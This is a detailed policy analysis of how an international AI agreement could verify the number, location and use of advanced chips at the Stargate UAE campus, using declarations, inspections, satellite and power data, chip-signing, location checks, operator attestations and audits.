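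| Type and number of chips | Those of its agencies, and of G42 if it asks; American companies' chips only if they report them | American companies' chips, if it orders them to report; G42's from licence records and perhaps its monitoring system |
| Serial numbers and connections | The same, with operators' help | The same, with operators' help |
| Use of the chips | Its own agencies' use, and G42's if it asks | American companies' use, if it has legal grounds to ask |

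The UAE could truthfully declare the sites and their power supply today. To declare the chips in American halls, it would have to collect counts from the tenants, which it could require as a condition of an electricity connection. American law probably would not stop a company from giving the UAE a count of its own machines. Emirati officials would need a way to test those counts, because otherwise the UAE would just be repeating the companies' statements in its own declaration.

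The United States could order Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle to report what they run in the Emirates, and its 2024 data-centre scheme already included a form for this. It may also learn a good deal about G42 through the company's monitoring system. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the system was meant to let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. If the pilot works, Washington could have more up-to-date information about G42's chips than about Microsoft's. But the system is voluntary, and G42 built it to enforce American export law. Washington would probably need G42's agreement to use the data in a declaration to an international body.

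Neither government could easily check the other's account of the Emirati armed forces' machines. The best outside evidence would be sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, which Scher and colleagues propose to compare with each state's register. Those records could show that a military buyer had received 5,000 chips when the UAE had declared only 3,000, but not where the other 2,000 were.

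## Could inspectors get in, and what could they establish?

Sales records might show that a buyer in the Emirates held 2,000 more chips than the UAE had declared, but inspectors would have to visit to find them. The Emirati government could refuse a visit. An American operator, or the US government acting through it, could limit inspectors to walking past locked cabinets. If everyone agreed, inspectors could establish fairly well how big a site was and how many chips it held, but they would have much more trouble working out what the chips were doing.

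### Whose consent a visit needs

An American export officer would need several parties' agreement to inspect Stargate UAE thoroughly. An international team would need further agreement, because some of its members might come from countries that the United States denies advanced technology.

| Party | What it could refuse on its own | What inspectors could still do |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Visas and entry to any site | Study satellite images and sales records |
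| Owner of the building, probably Khazna or G42 | Opening the doors, floor plans, electricity meters | The same, unless the UAE ordered the owner to open |
| Operator, announced as OpenAI and Oracle | Opening cabinets, showing serial numbers and job logs | Count racks from the aisle and read the building's meters |
| US government | Permission to show controlled technology to foreigners; it could also order an American operator not to cooperate | Whatever the building's owner could show them |
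| Customers, including Emirati agencies and foreign governments | Disclosure of their own records | Count the chips |

The first two consents would probably be given together, because Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. The operator would have to consent separately. If G42 owns the chips in the first cluster, its contract might let it open the cabinets without consent from OpenAI or Oracle, but nobody has published the contract.

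The technical literature mostly assumes these consents will be given. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements, seven of which rely on inspectors at the site, but it leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. That would give the UAE a strong reason to write inspection rights into its tenants' contracts before it signed an agreement.

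### When showing something counts as an export

Under US export regulations, showing controlled technical information to a foreigner generally counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export" inside the United States and a "deemed re-export" in a third country such as the UAE. Letting a foreigner look at equipment can also count, but only if it reveals controlled technical information.

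A Swiss inspector who counted racks and read serial numbers would probably not receive any export-controlled information. Oracle's engineers might need a licence before giving that inspector design documents for the servers, and BIS would probably refuse a licence for a Chinese inspector. Using only inspectors from friendly countries would be hard to negotiate, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives China a leading role, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a rule that keeps its nationals out of the largest AI site outside the United States. The United States could instead authorise named inspectors in advance and limit what they could see.

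By contrast, no specific US control on model weights appears to be in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but BIS never enforced it. The bureau formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Washington could still use its emergency powers to stop OpenAI from showing its weights, but it would rarely need to, because OpenAI has strong reasons of its own to keep them secret. An inspection plan that depended on seeing the weights would probably fail.

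### Does the site exist, and does its power match?

Satellites can detect large data centres without anyone's consent. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs rows of cooling equipment that few other buildings of its size have. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably identify sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 1 megawatt, the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel. A 100-kilowatt facility fits inside a 12-metre container.

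The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source image classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all of those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit is one of power, so each new generation of chips lets a builder fit more computing beneath it. By the measure in the draft by Scher and colleagues, one GB300 rack equals about 272 H100s:

10,000 kW ÷ 140 kW ≈ 71 racks

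71 racks × 272 ≈ 19,000 H100s

A site at the edge of visibility could therefore hold almost twice as much computing power as it could with H100s.

Thermal images can help show whether a hall is working, because coolers run warmer on a busy hall than on an empty one. Electricity records are more precise. A data centre's load, unlike an office's, hardly changes between day and night, but the same is true of cryptocurrency mines and smelters. The UAE has large aluminium smelters, so inspectors would need the customer's name as well as the load data. State-backed utilities supply the power, so the government could hand over the records at once. Inspectors who wanted independent figures would have to install their own meters.

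None of this rules out a carefully hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. They also give a rough ceiling on hidden chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace all but around a million of the rest.

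### Are the chips there?

Counting chips is the part of an inspection that works best today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates visits as established and highly effective. In its procedure, the company sends its inventory, rack plan and delivery records beforehand. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory and photograph the evidence.

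A sample can be small even in a very large hall. Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips on the list were missing, which would be about 1,000 of the 103,000 that Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could run. The probability that 300 randomly chosen chips would all be in place is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Checking 300 chips would therefore give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. They would also need to pick machines on the floor and look for them on the list, because a sample drawn from the list can't include a chip that the operator left off it.

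Labels can be faked, however. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers replaced servers they had already sent to China with non-working replicas carrying copied labels and serial numbers. During one inspection, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them and confirm that the machines actually run. Recent Nvidia chips each contain a unique secret key, so an inspector can send a chip a random number to sign, and a dummy could not produce the signature.

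Seals would be harder to use here than at a reactor, where the fuel stays shut in for a year or more. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, the first phase would need:

103,000 × 0.0045 ≈ 460 replacements a year

Workers would have to break a seal more than once a day, and newer machines may fail more often. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the devices engineers still have to design.

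Auditors can also work remotely, by telling staff with a live camera where to walk and which rack to open. The instructions would have to be unpredictable, since AI can now generate a convincing video feed. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote audits as moderately effective. They expect more from a method nobody uses yet, in which an inspectorate names a chip at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to an embassy or similar office. A chip in Shanghai could hardly reach Abu Dhabi in time. With a GB300, the owner would probably have to send a tray holding several chips, and the inspectorate would need a secure room to receive it.

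### Where are the chips between visits?

Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. Congestion or a roundabout route only makes a chip look farther away. Someone could make it look closer by using a faster private line or by taking over the server that does the timing.

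Engineers have built a basic version for H100s. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it would miss one that disappeared from a warehouse.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is not in China, but it would not show that somebody had driven a rack from the Abu Dhabi campus to the air base nearby.

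Nvidia's own version, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. A program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell chips such as the GB300, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia plans to make the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, and also promised physical checks after delivery.

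Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalty for ignoring it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips worldwide, about as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE could hold. Even if the requirement applied to Core42, it would not apply to Microsoft, Oracle or OpenAI, which are American, or presumably to the Emirati armed forces. Nvidia would hold the data and has no duty to show them to an international inspectorate.

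#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. In early December it was still awaiting final votes as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a campaigner with no legal training, quotes the committee's text at length. Under that text, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The quoted passages do not limit this to chips that need a licence, so the act could cover chips that G42 buys without one.

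The mechanism need not involve an inspection or a location signal. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted periodic certificates from an American company that kept secure control of the chips, and Rehman describes the March text as offering a choice of about four options. Commerce would decide, and it could accept a signed certificate for Microsoft's data halls in the UAE. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a company prepare for them, and that Commerce is allowed but not required to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. Such a register would be very useful to an inspectorate.

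If the bill became law this month, the deadline would fall in December 2027. Operators should have installed the chips for the first 200 megawatts by then, and the law may not apply to hardware already in place.

Nvidia may not privately share the industry's public doubts about whether tracking is feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it. His claim is reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision on 30 November to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe.

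### What are the chips doing?

An inspector in 2026 would have to rely mostly on records that the operator keeps, such as contracts, customer files and job logs. These can reveal some things that no instrument could. Under the November rule on remote access, for example, a data centre needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with the computing power of about 750 H100s. That is fewer than three GB300 racks, and the first phase could run about 1,430. Ownership documents might reveal that a customer using three racks was forbidden, which a power meter could not detect.

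Records are weaker evidence if the operator or its government wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of checks for that case:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what ran on them;
- devices on the cables between chips, which could copy the data they exchange;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with reruns of declared work;
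- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The reruns would work by sampling. While it trains a model, an operator saves copies at intervals. Inspectors later pick an interval at random, and a separate computer that both sides trust repeats that stretch of training with the same data and code. If the results match, the operator very probably did the work it declared. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work adds up to everything the cluster did. In a 30-day month, the first phase could supply:

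103,000 chips × 720 hours ≈ 74 million chip-hours

If sensors showed that the chips were busy 90 per cent of the time, they would have done about 67 million chip-hours of work. If the declared jobs accounted for only 60 million, the other 7 million would equal about 9,700 chips doing undeclared work all month.

This method can expose a large secret training run but not a small one. An error of 5 per cent in the accounts would hide about 5,000 GB300s. Those chips could take less than ten minutes to pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

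A simpler idea is to limit the network between groups of chips, because a large training run needs fast links. If inspectors confirmed that only slow links joined the groups, they could be fairly confident that nobody was using the whole hall for one training run. They would have to check the cables again after any maintenance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an operator could not alter its account afterwards.

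The technical layers of verification are not yet reliable against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the checks on and next to the chips until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that users might disguise forbidden work so that monitoring software classifies it as permitted, and that no check on declared chips can rule out secret data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey by Wasil and colleagues, recommended exercises in which experts try to cheat a proposed system, and the newer papers still recommend much the same thing.

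*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies five types of possible agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It says a scheme should prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Having an inspector read job logs can prove compliance but can't protect those secrets.

| Question | Usable in 2026 | Still only proposed or experimental |
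|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist, and does its power match? | Satellite and thermal images above about 10 megawatts; electricity records, if the UAE shares them | A reliable way to find small or well-hidden sites |
| Are the chips there? | Counts, sampled serial numbers, signed replies from running chips | Random returns, tamper-proof enclosures |
| Where are they between visits? | Nvidia's software, where the operator installs it | A network of timing servers that the inspectorate controls |
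| What are they doing? | Contracts, customer files, job logs, interviews | Traffic fingerprints, enforced network limits, sampled reruns that protect secrets |

Inspectors could interview staff without any new technology, but Emirati secrecy law would discourage staff in Abu Dhabi from talking. OpenAI's and Oracle's engineers would be better witnesses, since inspectors could talk to many of them in the United States.

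### Dispersed sites, military users and the war

The single campus announced in 2025 would be much easier to inspect than the dispersed network that Emirati officials were considering by September 2026. Suppose that the first gigawatt stays near Abu Dhabi and the other four go to 20 sites of 200 megawatts. Satellites reliably find sites a twentieth that size, so dispersal alone would not hide the new sites, but it would slow inspectors down. A team that visited four sites a month would need more than five months to see all 21.

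Sites inside mountains are a bigger problem. A tunnel hides the number and size of the halls, but not the heat. A site drawing 200 megawatts has to get rid of nearly 200 megawatts of heat, either through coolers on the surface or, near the coast of Fujairah, perhaps through pipes to the sea. Satellite images might then give a rough estimate of the site's total power use, but they would not show how many halls it had. Inspectors would want to survey the tunnel before the racks arrived and again after any new digging.

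Inspectors could give several days' notice of a count, because staff could not move 1,430 racks, each weighing more than a tonne, in a day or two. Checking how the racks are used would require records that staff could not alter, since they could stop a job and delete its logs in minutes.

The Emirati armed forces can receive advanced chips and can presumably also rent time in a commercial cloud, where their jobs would appear in the same logs as a bank's. Even with names removed, those logs could reveal when the military was busiest, which the UAE would not want to disclose during a war. The cleanest solution is to move military work into a separate hall with its own power supply and no fast link to the other machines. Inspectors would stay outside, but they could use a meter on the hall's power supply to work out the most hardware it could be running. A hall using 5 megawatts could run at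 most about 36 racks, or 2,600 GB300s. That is enough for substantial secret AI work, so an agreement would have to cap the size of such halls.

The site's position near Al Dhafra Air Base creates other difficulties for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald's procedure requires photographs marked with the time and place to be uploaded to an online database. For this campus, such a database would help Iran plan strikes. An inspectorate could instead keep the photographs in a sealed safe at the site and take away only its conclusions. The UAE might also refuse visits during missile attacks, and few inspectors would object. Sealed cameras could keep recording in the meantime if they had power.

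A successful strike would also make it harder to count the chips. An operator that had lost a hall could blame the attack for any missing chips, and inspectors would have to look for serial numbers in the wreckage. Damage to undersea cables would also disrupt location checks by forcing signals onto longer routes. The added delay would make chips look farther away than they are, so the usual result would be a false alarm.

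### How managed access might work at Stargate UAE

The UAE already accepts managed access, with its protections for secrets, at its nuclear sites. Nobody has published such a plan for the AI campus, but a visit could follow these steps:

1. The UAE and the United States approve a standing list of inspectors, and Washington authorises them in advance to see the equipment. The UAE sends the inspectorate an inventory and floor plan, which the operators have helped to prepare.
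2. Inspectors start outside the halls. They read the electricity meters and inspect the cooling plant. A reading far above what the declared racks could use would give them a reason to look for others.
3. Khazna or G42 opens the building. Escorts lead the inspectors along an agreed route with the screens switched off and any sensitive cabling covered. The inspectors count every rack and choose about 300 chips.
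4. Oracle's or OpenAI's staff open the trays, and the chosen chips sign random numbers that the inspectors have brought with them. Nobody outside the company needs to see a customer's file or a model's weights.
5. For checks on use, the operator gives the inspectors a record of jobs that lists the number of chips and hours but replaces customers' names with codes. Inspectors may ask to see the documents behind a few codes, in a room at the site, if the customers have agreed to this in their contracts.

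Inspectors could carry out the first four steps with existing technology. For the fifth, they would have to rely on the operator's honesty until engineers build a trusted computer that can rerun samples of the work and report only whether the results match. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI, but a server rack can change its task in seconds, unlike a fuel assembly, which does the same thing all year.

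The plan would also need a rule for disagreements. If OpenAI refused to open a cabinet, it would have to offer another way to account for the contents, such as letting the chips inside sign the inspectors' numbers over a cable. If that failed, the inspectors would report the cabinet's 72 chips as unverified.

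## Could statements by the cloud companies replace declarations by states?

An inspection would start from an inventory that the operators had helped to prepare, but a cheaper scheme would rely on the inventory alone. Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI or G42 would sign a statement of how many chips a site held, who used them and how the company secured them, and a state or treaty body would accept the statement unless it had reason to doubt it. These operator attestations could supply most of a declaration's content, because the companies know more about the machines than either government does. They could not replace the declaration, because a company is not a party to a treaty and cannot answer for machines that it does not run.

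### A person's signature and a chip's signature

In computing, "attestation" also means the kind of signed reply that inspectors could request from a running Nvidia chip. The reply shows that the chip is genuine and can also show which low-level software it is running. Anyone checking the signature relies on Nvidia to confirm that the signing key belongs to a real chip.

An operator attestation is a statement by a person, who can lie but can go to prison for doing so. A chip's signature is much harder to fake, but it doesn't show who rents the chip or whether the next hall holds 5,000 more. The two work best together. If Oracle signed a list of 103,000 serial numbers, an inspectorate could have a random sample of those chips sign messages, but the sample would not show that the list was complete.

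### What the companies already report

Large cloud companies pay outside firms to examine their security. Companies that pass an examination under ISO 27001, an international standard, receive a certificate, which they usually publish. Accountancy firms carry out SOC 2 audits under American standards and write a detailed report that normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Both examinations cover matters such as who can log in and how staff respond to a break-in, but the results normally don't include chip counts or customers' names.

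Microsoft's blog post of November 2025 is the closest thing to a public operator statement about chips in the UAE. It gave one total for chips already in the country and another for chips the company had permission to ship, but did not break either down by site or customer.

Companies also have to check their customers. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to keep fully reviewing end users and end uses even when they no longer need a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under a remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS expects chip sellers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's own customer checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners are behind a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*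 (2026) adds that if the data centre won't supply the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Nvidia and the server makers may therefore know more about G42's customers than BIS does.

Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing Chinese companies with computing above the rule's threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. A data centre that does not apply will in effect be claiming that it has no such customers.

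The November rule also introduced monthly reports on chips that American companies receive without a licence in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten says the recipients must report, while Morrison Foerster says whoever ships or transfers the chips must do so. The UAE is not one of the five countries, so a shipment to Microsoft in Malaysia could require a monthly report, while the same shipment to Abu Dhabi would not.

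BIS abolished its 2024 data-centre authorisation in the same rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under that scheme, BIS had asked operators for twice-yearly reports on inventory and customers, which came closest to an attestation. The rule did restate the licence requirement for UAE buyers outside the approved list, a requirement that might otherwise have lapsed.

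| Existing report | Who checks it | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certifier that the company hires | Customers | Usually the certificate, without the findings |
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm that the company hires | Customers, in confidence | Sometimes a short summary |
| Customer checks under the November rule | The chip seller | The seller, and BIS if it asks | Nothing |
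| Reports under G42's 2025 licences | BIS | BIS | Nothing |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Unnamed auditors and both governments, according to the UAE's ambassador | Presumably both governments | General descriptions |

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 says its advanced American chips will operate within a secure framework called the Regulated Technology Environment. It includes limits on who can enter the halls and log in, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logs, and the separation of controlled systems from others. G42 says these controls align with the "principles" of the US standards institute's catalogue of security controls, which is a weaker claim than saying they passed an assessment. Cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies normally have an outside assessor test such controls and report the failures, but no comparable report on G42 appears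 to be public.

In a press release carried by Medianet (2025), G42 said the framework was "approved under" the guidelines of the Commerce Department and BIS. This could mean that BIS approved the framework or that G42 concluded it met the guidelines. BIS presumably examined it before licensing up to 35,000 chips for G42 that month.

The framework was meant to let G42 use the chips in line with its licence obligations, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. Chips that have arrived without a licence since July 2026 carry no such obligations. G42 may still apply the framework to them, by choice or under terms the two governments have not published.

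According to its announcement, G42 intends its monitoring system to add checks on the chips' location and "token-level tracking" of their use. G42 does not specify whether "token" means a small piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential. Counting pieces of text would give a rough measure of how much work the models did for customers, while tracking credentials would show who had permission to use the machines. In the announcement, G42 also promises "structured engagement channels" with the relevant regulators but offers nothing to governments outside the arrangement.

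G42's separate Frontier AI Safety Framework promises internal audits and annual external reviews, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East. The framework covers the safety of G42's AI models, not the number or location of its chips.

### What a usable statement would contain

An inspectorate would need a standard form that covered every site on the same date. For each site, the operator could state:

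- which halls it runs, and which halls in the same building it does not;
- the number of chips of each model, with serial numbers in a confidential annex;
- who owns the chips and who controls the administrator accounts;
- each customer above a set amount of computing, under a code name, with the countries of its headquarters and ultimate owner;
- the security standard it follows, the date of the last outside test and any failures;
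- changes since the previous statement.

A senior officer should sign each statement and take personal responsibility for it. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle would both have to sign, because nobody has explained how they will divide the work. If G42 owns the chips, it should sign the inventory too.

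The choice of auditor may matter as much as the form. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the plants cut their pollution. An inspectorate could likewise appoint the auditors and charge the operators a levy to pay them.

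### Do the new audits of AI companies reach Abu Dhabi?

In 2026 American politicians and companies moved towards outside checks on AI developers. These checks concern a developer's models and safety practices, and would cover a data centre abroad only incidentally.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are to set up internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Microsoft, Oracle and G42 did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing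 method.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments, which concern the monitoring and behaviour of models and do not mention data centres. OpenAI's auditor might want to check whether the company's monitoring also worked in Abu Dhabi, but the accord would not oblige OpenAI to arrange a visit.

Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded evaluators (outside experts who work within the company), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could learn a lot about how OpenAI uses its computing power. There is no public sign that either pledge gives them access to sites abroad, and Anthropic is not among the announced operators of the campus.

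Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the results. California and New York have comparable safety laws but require no audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold given in Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE ran at full speed, they could pass it in about three days:

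1,430 racks × 272 H100s per rack ≈ 389,000 H100s

389,000 H100s × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 257,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

Real training runs are slower, but even at a third of that speed the cluster would need only nine days.

The Illinois law applies to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so training a model in the Emirates would not exempt it. The law could even cover G42 if the company trained and sold a large enough model. The audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, according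 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

If OpenAI kept unreleased weights in Abu Dhabi, its auditor would have a reason to examine security there, but no duty to count the chips or identify other users of the building. The audit would not cover Oracle if it only ran machines for others. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a foreign government could not sue over a bad audit. The rules on auditors might still be a useful model for an inspectorate, though nobody will know how well they work until 2028 at the earliest.

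### Which law would punish a false statement?

Knowingly giving a US government agency false information is a federal crime, and export law has its own penalties for misleading BIS. Microsoft and Oracle are also listed companies, so investors could sue over a seriously false public statement. But if Microsoft sent its statement only to an international body, the ordinary offence of lying to the US government would probably not apply.

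An AI agreement could copy the reporting system used for the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies report certain activities to BIS, and the US government uses their reports in its declarations under the Convention. If cloud companies reported in the same way, a false report about a data centre in Abu Dhabi would also be a false report to the US government.

G42 would be harder to punish. If it reported to an Emirati agency, few officials would be eager to prosecute, because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If it reported to BIS, the bureau could remove it from the approved list, but American prosecutors would struggle to bring a manager in Abu Dhabi to court. G42 might also dispute BIS's right to ask about rented computing. BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote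 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule appears to assert wider authority.

### How far could a treaty body rely on a company?

One advantage of company statements over national declarations is that Microsoft could report in the same form everywhere it operates, and inspectors could compare its worldwide chip total with Nvidia's sales records. If Nvidia had sold Microsoft a million chips and Microsoft's statements accounted for only 960,000, the gap would be too large for ordinary breakdowns to explain. No host state, including the UAE, could discover that gap from the data centres on its own territory alone.

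The obvious objection is that the company would be vouching for itself. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into suspected chip diversion involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. The department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later, rather than relying on Megaspeed's word. If the investigators' suspicions were correct, a signed statement from Megaspeed would have been worthless without an outside check. Microsoft has a much larger reputation to lose, but it also has more customers and contracts to protect.

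Auditors could reduce that problem, but they could not give the other members of an agreement a claim against the company. If China found that Oracle had left 10,000 chips out of its statement, it could not accuse Oracle of breaking a treaty Oracle had never signed. The United States could answer that it was not responsible for a private company's mistake. If Washington had adopted the statement as its own declaration, the omission would be an American breach, so Washington would have had good reason to check the figures first.

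Customers' contracts may also forbid disclosure. A foreign government that joined G42's Digital Embassies plan to keep its data under its own law might object even if G42 reported only a code name and a number of chip-hours. Operators could put an exception for inspectors in new contracts, but they would have to renegotiate the existing ones.

A company also cannot account for capacity it does not run. Microsoft could truthfully report every chip in its data centres without knowing about a cluster inside a mountain in Fujairah. Even if all eight approved American companies and G42 reported honestly, their statements would leave out the Emirati armed forces' own machines, and no company could certify that the combined list covered the whole country.

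Only the Emirati government could try to declare a national total, and it could base that total partly on the companies' statements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The UAE could demand the same figures from its tenants and add the machines of its own agencies.
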